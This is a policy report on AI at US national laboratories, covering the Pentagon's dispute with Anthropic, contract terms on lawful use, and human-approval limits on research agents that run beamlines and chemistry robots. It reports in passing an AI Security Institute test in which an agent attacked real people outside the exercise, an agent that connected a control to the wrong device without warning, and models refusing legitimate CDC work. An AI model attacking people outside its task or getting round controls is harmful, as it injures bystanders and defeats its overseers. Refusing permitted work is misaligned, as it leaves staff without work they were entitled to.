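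In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not its bans on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It kept the ban on autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude was reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It kept the surveillance ban partly because it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

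On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

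Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post account in which the argument reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the supply-chain designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several organisations that run laboratories also do research for the military, so on its face the ban would have prevented them from buying Claude even for unclassified science. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to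 order such a boycott.

The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the justification for it, sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### How the dispute reached the laboratories

The president's directive applied to the Energy Department too, although the dispute was about a Pentagon contract. On 2 March NNSA told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and issued stop-work orders to the company. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate agency that licenses civilian reactors, had already refused a request to authorise Claude.

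Laboratory staff therefore had to stop using Claude on NNSA's projects for a reason unrelated to how they were using it. Neither their operating contractor nor Anthropic made the decision. NNSA's instruction covered only work it funded, so a Livermore scientist with a different sponsor may have been able to continue, at least until the department finished its review.

The orders presumably also stopped the joint work on nuclear safeguards, since NNSA was Anthropic's partner in it. Anthropic could keep running the nuclear classifier by itself, but it would need NNSA's experts to update the warning signs. A dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models thus put at risk a safeguard against misuse by the public.

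On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the president's directive and Hegseth's orders. The injunction put the agencies back where they had been on 27 February, but it left them free to stop using Claude for any lawful reason. NNSA was therefore allowed, but not required, to restart the joint work, and it is unclear from the court's account whether it did.

### Two courts and two supply-chain laws

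Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The California court decided the first case on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The first statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term does not fit that description.

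The agencies that had cut off Claude argued that they were only choosing between software products, but Lin held that the Energy Department and seven other agencies had issued final orders to carry out the president's directive, and that those orders were unlawful. She rejected the same claim against five more, including NASA and the Commerce Department, which had taken only interim steps.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the second case for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The second statute, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person does not need a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic could not switch off a model the Pentagon already had,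 but Anthropic trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. The majority also held that the Pentagon could make "a clean break" without first examining each contractor's uses of Claude. The government may therefore choose to conduct a review like the one OpenAI promised at Los Alamos, but under this ruling it does not have to try one before excluding a firm.

The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic, and cited Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused to accept a contract term. Lin's explanation better fits the speed of the events and Michael's friendly email. The majority's is also plausible, since Hegseth had ordered the term for every AI contract and Anthropic was the firm that had refused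 it.

The rulings can coexist because the definitions differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

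For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain, but the Energy Department cannot rely on the president's February directive to do the same. MeriTalk reported in April that the Pentagon's label also bars its contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. A laboratory that does research for the Pentagon therefore probably cannot use Claude on those projects, even if other staff there use it for Energy Department work.

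The D.C. Circuit's decision may eventually affect the laboratories more directly, because the 2018 law gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies. An Energy Secretary could try the same argument against a firm that refused a term on laboratory use.

### How Anthropic returned to favour

Anthropic was among the largest contributors to the Genesis Mission in October 2026, although it had not settled with the Pentagon. Three things seem to explain its return.

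Anthropic was already an Energy Department partner when the dispute became public, having signed its memorandum in December 2025. In late March, the injunction removed the legal obstacle to working with civilian agencies. The government also wanted to use Mythos for cybersecurity. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, and news reports in the court record indicate that the National Security Agency and NASA started using the model at about that time. The Commerce Department's order in June to withdraw two models interrupted the improvement in relations but did not end it.

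These events explain why Anthropic could return, but not whether it kept the same usage policy for laboratory staff or agreed to a looser one. The October pledge does not settle this either, because the conditions would normally be in a licence.

### Should a vendor be able to refuse a lawful use?

Officials argue that voters and courts can hold the government to account for how it uses force, while a company answers to its owners. Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. If so, the arrangement would have been impractical for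 missile defence, where officers might have only minutes to act. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that she worried about private companies making decisions about warfare that ultimately belong to states (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

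Anthropic's main answer is that it knows its models. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from studying what Claude can do and how it fails. He did not question the department's expertise in running operations, and he offered several times to help the military move to another supplier. Declining to sell a product for a particular purpose is an ordinary business decision.

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. They disagree about whether a firm may attach conditions to a sale, and about what the government may do to a firm that insists on them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If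 she is right, a firm has much less practical freedom to refuse once the government depends on its product.

Both arguments change when the user is a laboratory scientist. The officials' point about urgency becomes much weaker. A chemist whose request Claude refuses may lose an afternoon of work, but can try another model or go back to older software. Even at the weapons laboratories, a study of how warheads age can take years, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate an exception.

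The argument about public authority remains strong, because Congress and the president decide whether the United States keeps nuclear weapons, and NNSA carries out that decision. A firm that objects can decline to supply the weapons laboratories. But if it agrees to supply them, it is poorly placed to approve or reject individual projects, because most of its staff cannot see the information they would need. It would do better to agree on broad categories of work before it delivers the model.

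The firm also has a weaker claim to know its own models when a laboratory uses them. Anthropic has tested Claude widely and can reasonably warn about certain kinds of mistakes, but it has less basis for judging how well Claude predicts the behaviour of plutonium, because the laboratories have the data and the specialists. Laboratories have good reason to consult a firm for what it knows, but less reason to let it ban a field of research on that basis.

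Anthropic's two bans would rarely affect laboratory work. Laboratories do not fight wars, although their researchers might help design software that later selects targets. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" seems to cover the use of an autonomous weapon and not the earlier research, but a firm and NNSA could easily disagree about that.

Laboratory scientists are more likely to have the problem that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its commercial partners to adapt the model to the agency's mission, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A biologist who studies pathogens at Livermore could need the same kind of exception. The firm and the customer would then want the same outcome and would mostly have to verify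 the user's identity.

### What the Pentagon's contracts say

An article in Lawfare argued that the deeper, structural problem was that the government was using purchasing contracts to settle questions they were never designed for. The Pentagon's contracts are the clearest example, and some of them are now public.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the documents and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the firms agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting, and that all four contracts provide for information to flow both ways.

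The contracts also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which a firm predicts the risks of models it has not yet released, according to a passage reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Firms can use these exercises to warn the Pentagon, which can then decide for itself what to do.

One document calls for OpenAI to deliver models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation and later said it was not. The Pentagon has promised to provide the correct document.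 The episode shows at least that the Pentagon wanted this term, but not that OpenAI agreed to it.

Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. That would be alarming in a public product but is less so on a closed system with cleared users. A model that refused every question about nuclear weapons would be of little use to the Los Alamos staff who maintain them. A greater danger is that someone might steal such a model, or that the firm might remove behavior that protects users from mistakes along with the refusals, such as warning them when a calculation looks unsafe.

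OpenAI signed another contract on 27 February, the day of the president's directive, for use on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. The Intercept reads the contract as still allowing any use the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate. If the contract mainly restates current law and policy, the government could loosen its limits by changing the policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more.

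Other firms accepted similar language. By 1 May, seven companies had signed agreements with the Pentagon covering classified networks under "lawful operational use" terms, according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms*.

### The government's general purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, nearly extended the same approach to the civilian government. Its draft clause from March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, was meant for all its AI contracts. Lawyers at Baker Botts pointed out that the clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also override a vendor's conflicting commercial terms, including its safety policies.

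Industry objected, and GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of the next update to its standard contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). In June, GSA published a much narrower version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new licence covers only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and only the features the vendor sells commercially. GSA took comments until early August and does not appear to have issued a final text.

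Because of the June version's limit to commercial features, an agency that bought an ordinary model would have no general right to a special one that refused fewer requests. It would have to negotiate for that separately.

| Document | What the government may use the model for | Limits beyond the law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's arrangement at Los Alamos, January 2025 | Research at the three weapons laboratories, including nuclear security | A review of use cases; OpenAI did not say who decides | Full text does not appear to be public |
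| Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon, January 2026 | Most military and intelligence work | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon rejected it |
| Hegseth's order, January 2026 | Any lawful use | None | Covers the Pentagon's AI contracts |
| OpenAI's classified Pentagon contract, February 2026 | Any use the government considers lawful, in The Intercept's reading | Two principles that OpenAI says it shares with the Pentagon | Signed; partly redacted |
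| GSA's draft clause, March 2026 | Any lawful government purpose | None; the clause overrides the vendor's terms | Replaced in June |
| GSA's revised clause, June 2026 | The purposes in each contract | Whatever the contract leaves out | Proposal |

Hegseth's order applies to the Pentagon's contracts and GSA's clause would apply to GSA's, so neither automatically covers the laboratories. The contractors that operate the laboratories make their own purchases, and could accept a usage policy that the Pentagon would reject, unless the Energy Department told them not to. A contractor that wants its weapons designers to use a commercial model should get that use written into the licence, because a firm's standard terms are likely to forbid it.

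## Who limits what research agents may do on their own?

A licence can specify what laboratory staff may use a model for. If the model also operates equipment, someone has to decide how much it may do before a person checks its work. So far, the engineers and scientists who connect agents to instruments have mostly made that decision, and nearly all of them work for the laboratories' operating contractors. The White House and the Energy Department have called for more autonomous research but do not appear to have published a limit on it.

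A research agent works in a loop. Its language model chooses a software tool, such as one that reads a sensor or moves a motor, then uses the result to choose the next one, until it has finished the task.

### Three systems and their approval rules

Berkeley Lab in California runs the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator that produces intense X-rays for experiments at stations called beamlines. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes control software, still in testing, that lets Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 operate a beamline. In May 2026 a scientist typed a two-sentence request for an autonomous scan that would move two motors and measure the current in a detector. Claude configured a separate program that chooses each measurement based on the results so far, started the scan on the real equipment, and reported the settings.

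An operator must answer a yes-or-no prompt before Claude moves a motor farther than a set distance or takes a destructive step, such as aborting a scan and resetting. Claude is also allowed to do less when an ordinary user is logged in than when a staff member is. The laboratory's developers built these rules into the software and made the distance adjustable. They see the rules as a way to catch mistakes, and rely on the motor controllers and separate radiation and access systems to protect people and equipment. Those controllers and systems block unsafe commands regardless of who sends them.

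Another session at the same beamline shows why they were right to separate the two. A scientist asked Claude to build a control panel for moving samples. Claude warned that it was unsure about one motor but gave no warning when it connected another control to the wrong device, and the scientist had to correct it. Someone approving that step might easily have missed the error, but a motor's built-in travel limit works even if nobody notices a mistake.

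Argonne, near Chicago, uses agents at its own X-ray source. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a person confirm any consequential or irreversible action. However, BAIT MCP, a connector Argonne staff built between agents and instruments, has no approval step, so the hardware moves as soon as an agent sends a command to set a device. The staff left this step out deliberately because they think approval belongs in the agent program, where the operator can see it. They warn that an agent program without an approval step will operate hardware with nobody reviewing its actions.

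That program may be a commercial product. Du and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the standard programs that suit work without images. If beamline staff choose one and the laboratory keeps the firm's default settings, those settings could determine when a scientist sees an approval prompt.

Argonne's own program lets users require approval for any tool, and requires it by default for tools that run Python or Bash code, according to *EAA* (2026). Code is a greater concern than motors because the motor tools reject positions outside a fixed range, while a script can do almost anything the computer allows.

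Argonne is more cautious with the accelerator itself, because every beamline depends on it. Agents there mostly read data. They may change only listed settings within fixed limits, and in practice they do so only for well-defined measurements. The software cannot yet resolve conflicts when two agents try to adjust the same part of the machine. Du and colleagues say this has not been a problem while agents can change so little, but they expect it to become one as agents gain autonomy. In October the Department of Energy funded a project led by Berkeley Lab to build a shared AI platform that will run accelerators autonomously across the laboratories, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

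Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State has a chemistry agent called AutoLabs, which uses an OpenAI model to turn a written request into instructions for a robot called Big Kahuna (*Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*, 2026). The robot can mix, heat, stir and filter samples with little human help, and PNNL says it allows five to ten times as many experiments as working by hand. AutoLabs produced usable instructions for all five experiments in PNNL's test.

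PNNL says experts guide the overall strategy while the agent handles the detailed steps and checks them. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the system still needs an expert in the loop. It is less clear whether the software enforces this or PNNL's staff simply work this way. The difference matters because anyone can download AutoLabs, and another laboratory might use it with fewer experts.

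### The order's review of robotic laboratories

Executive Order 14363 promotes autonomous research and does not list any action that an agent must leave to a person. Section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Energy Secretary to provide agents that explore designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows, as well as tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing".

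Section 3(e) of the order is the most likely source of a limit. It gave the Secretary 240 days to review robotic laboratories and production facilities that could carry out AI-directed experiments at the national laboratories and other federal sites. The review had to cover the "technical and operational standards needed". These could include rules on human approval, although the order does not mention any. Even if the review identifies a missing standard, it does not put that standard into force.

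The review was due on 22 July 2026. That day, the Department of Energy announced its first Genesis project awards (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). It does not appear to have published the review, and the order did not require it to. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the department finished the review or whether the review recommended an autonomy limit.

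The standard Data Use Agreement for Genesis projects lets the laboratory and the firm decide whether to require human approval, so some teams may have agreed on strict limits. The December 2025 memoranda, which do not appear to be public, could also mention the subject.

Official targets mostly favour more autonomy. The department's list of national challenges includes "Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories", and the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for investment in such laboratories. The SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee, which advises the department, goes further in *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs* (2026) by listing "75% autonomy for routine experimental cycles" as a measure of success for research on permanent magnets. The panel's vice chair, Pushmeet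 Kohli, works for Google DeepMind, so an AI firm has a say in these goals, although the panel can only advise.

The percentage of steps an agent takes without asking is a poor guide to safety because it ignores how risky each step is. An agent that takes every measurement alone but asks a chemist before each heating step could reach 75 per cent, and so could one that heats without permission but asks about the measurements.

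The Department of Energy is more careful about nuclear reactors. Its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* promises "human-in-the-loop workflows" for designing, licensing and operating them, but does not specify which decisions the humans would make.

The Department of Energy is also still funding some of the research needed to set sensible limits. *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) describes four robotics projects that the department chose in October and expects to produce safety practices, software and training material. One of them, led by Brookhaven in New York State, will study when robotic autonomy is reliable and catalogue verified failures. Laboratories are already using agents as this work begins, which is reasonable when an agent controls a microscope but harder to defend when it controls equipment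 that could injure someone.

### The laboratories' safety cycle

A laboratory can restrain an agent without a special rule for agents, because a standard clause in the operating contracts already requires a five-step cycle that the department calls Integrated Safety Management. The contractor must define the work, analyse its hazards, set controls, do the work within those controls, and learn from the results. It must submit a description of its system for the department's approval, and the department can order it to stop work that endangers people.

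A chemist who wants to heat a solvent describes the reaction and works out with a safety specialist what could catch fire. They agree on a fume hood, a maximum quantity and a temperature limit. She then does the work as agreed and reports anything unexpected, so that the next plan can be better.

An agent changes the first two steps, because it may choose the next experiment after seeing the last result. The contractor cannot analyse the hazards of an experiment that the agent has not yet chosen, so it has to analyse the whole range of experiments the agent could choose, and make that range narrow enough for the analysis to be useful. A list of allowed chemicals, with a maximum quantity for each, is much easier to assess than an instruction to find a better battery material.

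The third and fourth steps suit an agent better. Du and colleagues recommend treating the agent as a "fallible operator" and building limits on speed, travel and exposure into the equipment's firmware or control software. The machine then won't carry out a command outside those limits, whatever led the agent to send it. A tired technician might skip a written step, but a physical stop blocks the motor whether a technician or an agent sends the command.

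Written instructions are a weaker limit than technical controls. The trade magazine GEN reports a proposal to tell agents that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a good rule for people designing a system, but a model may misread or ignore it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent with internet access acted against real people outside the exercise. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the agent that its target was real and uninvolved, the agent was no less likely to attack. This suggests that written limits may not hold without technical controls.

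The cycle also assumes that workers are competent. A laboratory trains a person, checks what they have learned, and gradually trusts them with more, and an agent can go through a similar process. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes an agent that learned to prepare the tip of a very sensitive microscope. At first it had to ask permission before acting, and its operators later gave it more freedom. In two final runs it prepared usable tips with no human help after the initial prompt.

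But unlike a qualified technician, an agent may have its model replaced overnight. Argonne's staff have repeatedly swapped models and agent programs without changing the instrument software. This is convenient, but an agent could keep permissions it qualified for with a different model. A contractor could address this by treating a new model as a change in the work, which would require returning to the hazard analysis. Otherwise, a firm's routine update might change how an agent behaves around dangerous equipment without anyone at the laboratory reviewing the change.

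A chemist who smells solvent will stop, even if the written plan does not mention smells, and the department's rules let workers stop a job that puts someone in imminent danger. An agent can detect only what its sensors measure, but it can record every command and result, which gives the contractor much better material for the fifth step than most people's notes do.

### Why the firms' autonomy thresholds do not help much

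AI firms also write about autonomy in their safety frameworks, but in a different sense. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework set a threshold at a model that could help each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. Both firms were worried that AI might speed up the development of more powerful AI. Reaching such a threshold mainly triggers stronger protection against theft and misuse, or further safeguards inside the firm.

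A laboratory needs to know whether a particular agent will damage its equipment, such as by overheating a flask. That risk depends at least as much on the equipment and permissions the laboratory gives the model as on the model's capabilities, and the firm may not know what the laboratory has given it. A model far below the firms' capability thresholds could overheat a flask by entering one wrong number, but even one far above them would be harmless to the flask if it could only read the thermometer.

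The thresholds are still useful as a warning. A model that can carry out long research projects by itself is more likely to find a way around a badly designed control. When a firm announces that a new model has crossed a threshold, a contractor has good reason to check whether its limits on the model are built into the hardware or only written in a prompt.

### An example: chemical syntheses overnight

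Suppose a laboratory uses a firm's model in an agent that looks for better battery chemicals. In the evening, the agent proposes 20 syntheses, orders missing ingredients, and runs the reactions for which it has everything in stock, while the chemist in charge goes home. The table shows who could set each permission, based on the usual contracts, though individual laboratories might divide them differently.

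| Permission | Firm | Operating contractor | Department | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Sets usage limits and can suspend access, if it hosts the model | Sets the budget and chooses which models the agent may use | Sets cybersecurity requirements | The model may become unavailable, or change, during a run |
| Purchasing | No direct role | Decides who may buy what, and up to what price | Oversees the purchasing system | A check on price may miss a hazard |
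| Materials | Can train the model to refuse some dangerous requests | Approves chemicals, quantities and storage | Sets worker-safety and environmental requirements | Two permitted chemicals may react dangerously |
| Temperature limits | No direct role | Sets them in the equipment's controllers | Approves the safety case for hazardous work | A reaction may heat itself past the limit |
| Stopping | Can cut off a model that it hosts | Can stop the agent and the equipment | Can order the contractor to stop work | Nobody may be there to notice the problem |

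An experiment at the University of Toronto came close to the unattended part of this example. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent control of an instrument that identifies the chemicals in a sample. The agent had helped design a set of 28 small test mixtures to find the best way to make a dye, and chemists had reviewed the design. A researcher then approved the goal, the measuring method, the samples and the number of measurements once, at the start. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

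The software enforced most of the limits well. It refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one that the agent made before the researcher had switched on its access. But about 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher decided to measure every sample, which meant raising the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went directly into the database and bypassed the approval process. The request was harmless and came from a person, but it shows that the strength of an approved limit depends on the controls over who can edit it.

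The checks that Liu and colleagues list cover the sample, the method and the state of the instrument, but not whether the chemicals could react violently. This omission hardly mattered in Toronto, where each mixture was 0.2 millilitres and contained about 0.2 milligrams of the starting material. A quantity limit like that prevents most accidents even if the software cannot assess chemical hazards. A laboratory that let an agent make larger batches would need a hazard check for each new mixture.

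The firm's safeguards would probably not catch a dangerous mixture of ordinary chemicals, because firms look mainly for requests that could help someone make a weapon. Mixing an ordinary oxidiser with an ordinary solvent can start a fire, and the agent might describe that plan in the same words as a safe one. The contractor's chemists therefore have to either approve each mixture or list combinations that the equipment will never make.

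Purchasing is easier to control because deliveries take time. A chemical the agent orders at midnight will not reach the bench before morning, so a person can review the order without slowing the overnight run. That person should check the hazard as well as the price, since some dangerous chemicals are cheap. If the laboratory has an automated stockroom, this delay disappears, and the contractor needs to limit what the agent may withdraw.

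Temperature limits belong in the heater's controller, with a separate cut-off that the agent cannot change, but a controller cannot check whether a recipe is sensible. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), about an agent that operates a coating machine, distinguishes limits enforced by the machine from those set by the project's own policy. Limits on how fast the power may rise and how long a run may last were policy, so the machine would not necessarily have stopped an agent that broke them. A chemistry laboratory could make the same choice without realising it, for example by fixing a maximum temperature in the controller but leaving the heating rate to written instructions.

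The contractor also has to choose how often a person gives approval. If a chemist must approve every step, she has to stay awake all night, and she may start approving without reading. If she approves the whole run once, as in Toronto, she has to foresee more of what could go wrong. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise from a quantum physics experiment. Software simulates an agent's code and authorises it if every operation stays within each device's limits, but a person must authorise sensitive actions. In the overnight example, the agent could run familiar reactions and leave the unfamiliar ones until morning. This would delay the unfamiliar reactions by a few hours, which seems a small loss.

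A less obvious danger is that the firm hosting the model can suspend it during a run for reasons unrelated to the experiment. The government's letter about Fable 5 arrived late in the afternoon, so an agent that depended on Fable could have lost its model just as an overnight run began. Some agent programs switch to a backup model when the first one fails. Du and colleagues recommend making the switch visible to the user or requiring human approval, because the backup may behave differently. At night, it is usually safer to finish the current step under fixed software and start nothing new.

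Stopping the agent can leave the experiment unsafe. If the firm cuts off the model while a flask is hot, the heater may stay on, and an operator who cuts power to the whole bench may also stop the cooling. The contractor has to decide in advance what each machine should do when it loses contact with the agent. It also needs sensors that can trigger that response without the agent, and someone on call who is allowed to shut everything down. The department could issue a directive requiring all of this at every laboratory, but for now each contractor has to work it out for its own equipment.

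## Who must disclose what, and to whom?

If one of those overnight reactions caught fire, the operating contractor would have to report the fire to the Energy Department. The contractor would probably have no legal duty to tell the firm whose model chose the reaction, and the firm might never find out. The government might also know of a weakness in the same model that it could not explain to the firm. Congress, the president, the department, two states and the European Union have each written some of the disclosure rules, and firms have added promises of their own.

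### What firms tell the government

AI firms now seem to have no general federal duty to report their safety tests. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require such reports, including red-teaming results, from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the remaining arrangements are voluntary, including the CAISI agreements and the framework under Executive Order 14409.

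Firms sometimes refuse pre-release government testing. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. The institute had worked with Anthropic before, and the decision reportedly caused concern inside the British government.

Anthropic's June promises to the US government are firmer, because breaking them could bring back the export controls. It said it would notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant misuse and jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. It also said it would show officials its reports on malicious use before publishing them, and join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Executive Order 14409 created.

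Anthropic did not define "significant", set a deadline or list the counterparts. It named several agencies it had worked with on the order but not the Energy Department, although "relevant national security agencies" could include NNSA. A laboratory that runs Claude might therefore learn about a serious jailbreak from news reports rather than from Anthropic.

A firm that shares an unreleased model will want the government to keep it confidential. Executive Order 14409 makes the government's early access subject to "appropriate" requirements, including ones on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. Because these requirements restrict the government, they mainly protect the firm, but they could also stop testers from warning a laboratory that is about to install the model. The order does not specify whether the confidentiality requirements end when the model is released, and the framework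 that might do so is unpublished.

### Why the government cannot always explain a dangerous answer

Information also has to travel the other way, and for nuclear weapons the main obstacle is a binding law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified. Restricted Data is classified automatically, whereas an ordinary military secret is classified only when an official decides that its release would do harm.

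A chatbot asked about a bomb component might combine several public papers to give a specific dimension. If that dimension is correct and the government has not declassified it, the answer is Restricted Data, whereas a wrong number is only a mistake. The people who could check may not tell the firm which it is.

The courts have never settled how far this rule binds people outside the government. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Act's main criminal penalties apply only to people who intend to harm the United States or help another country, or who have reason to believe the data will be used that way. A firm whose model produced a secret by accident is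 therefore unlikely to be prosecuted.

If a model's answer contains classified information, the firm might keep the answer in its logs, show it to the staff who review misuse, or train a later model on it. Any of these could spread the information through a company that has no permission to hold it.

NNSA avoided this by testing Claude on a top-secret system, but the results were then hard to share outside that system. The partners have used three workarounds, each with a drawback.

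A firm can employ people with security clearances, as OpenAI does for its work with the weapons laboratories. These employees can learn why an answer is dangerous, but most of the engineers who would have to fix the model must act on their advice without being told why.

The government can also give the firm only a summary of its findings. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with it. A summary may be enough to show that a new model is riskier than the last one, but it will not help Anthropic find the training data responsible or argue that a score was too harsh or too lenient.

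The same card says that Anthropic relies on its partners for nuclear and radiological evaluations and runs none itself. Less than a month later, NNSA issued its stop-work orders over the Pentagon dispute. If the testing stopped as well, Anthropic had no evaluations of its own to replace it.

The third method is to build a filter from a list of unclassified warning signs, as NNSA and Anthropic did with the nuclear classifier. Such a filter can only detect what the list describes. NNSA has to leave out any sign that would itself give away a secret, so the filter may be weakest on the most sensitive questions.

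No published rule requires the government to share more than this, and Executive Order 14409 lets officials decide whether to share its cyber assessments.

### What joint research can keep confidential

Most of what a laboratory and a firm learn together is not classified, but the law still lets them keep much of it private. The statute on CRADAs, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids the disclosure of a firm's own trade secrets and confidential business information, with no time limit. The agency may also protect results of the joint research for up to five years after the parties develop them, but only if those results would have counted as confidential had the firm supplied them.

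Suppose that in March 2027 a laboratory and a firm discover that their materials agent invents measurements when a sensor fails. The firm could argue that the finding is commercially sensitive, and the Energy Department could keep it from the public until March 2032, when nobody would still be using the model. But the statute uses the word "may", so the department could also refuse to protect a finding that other users needed to know about.

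In 2021 Congress allowed agencies to extend the protection to a total of 30 years for information that could need that long to reach the market, citing nuclear technology as an example. A hazard test should not qualify by itself because it is not being developed for the market. An agency might still protect it along with the technology it concerns, such as a reactor design.

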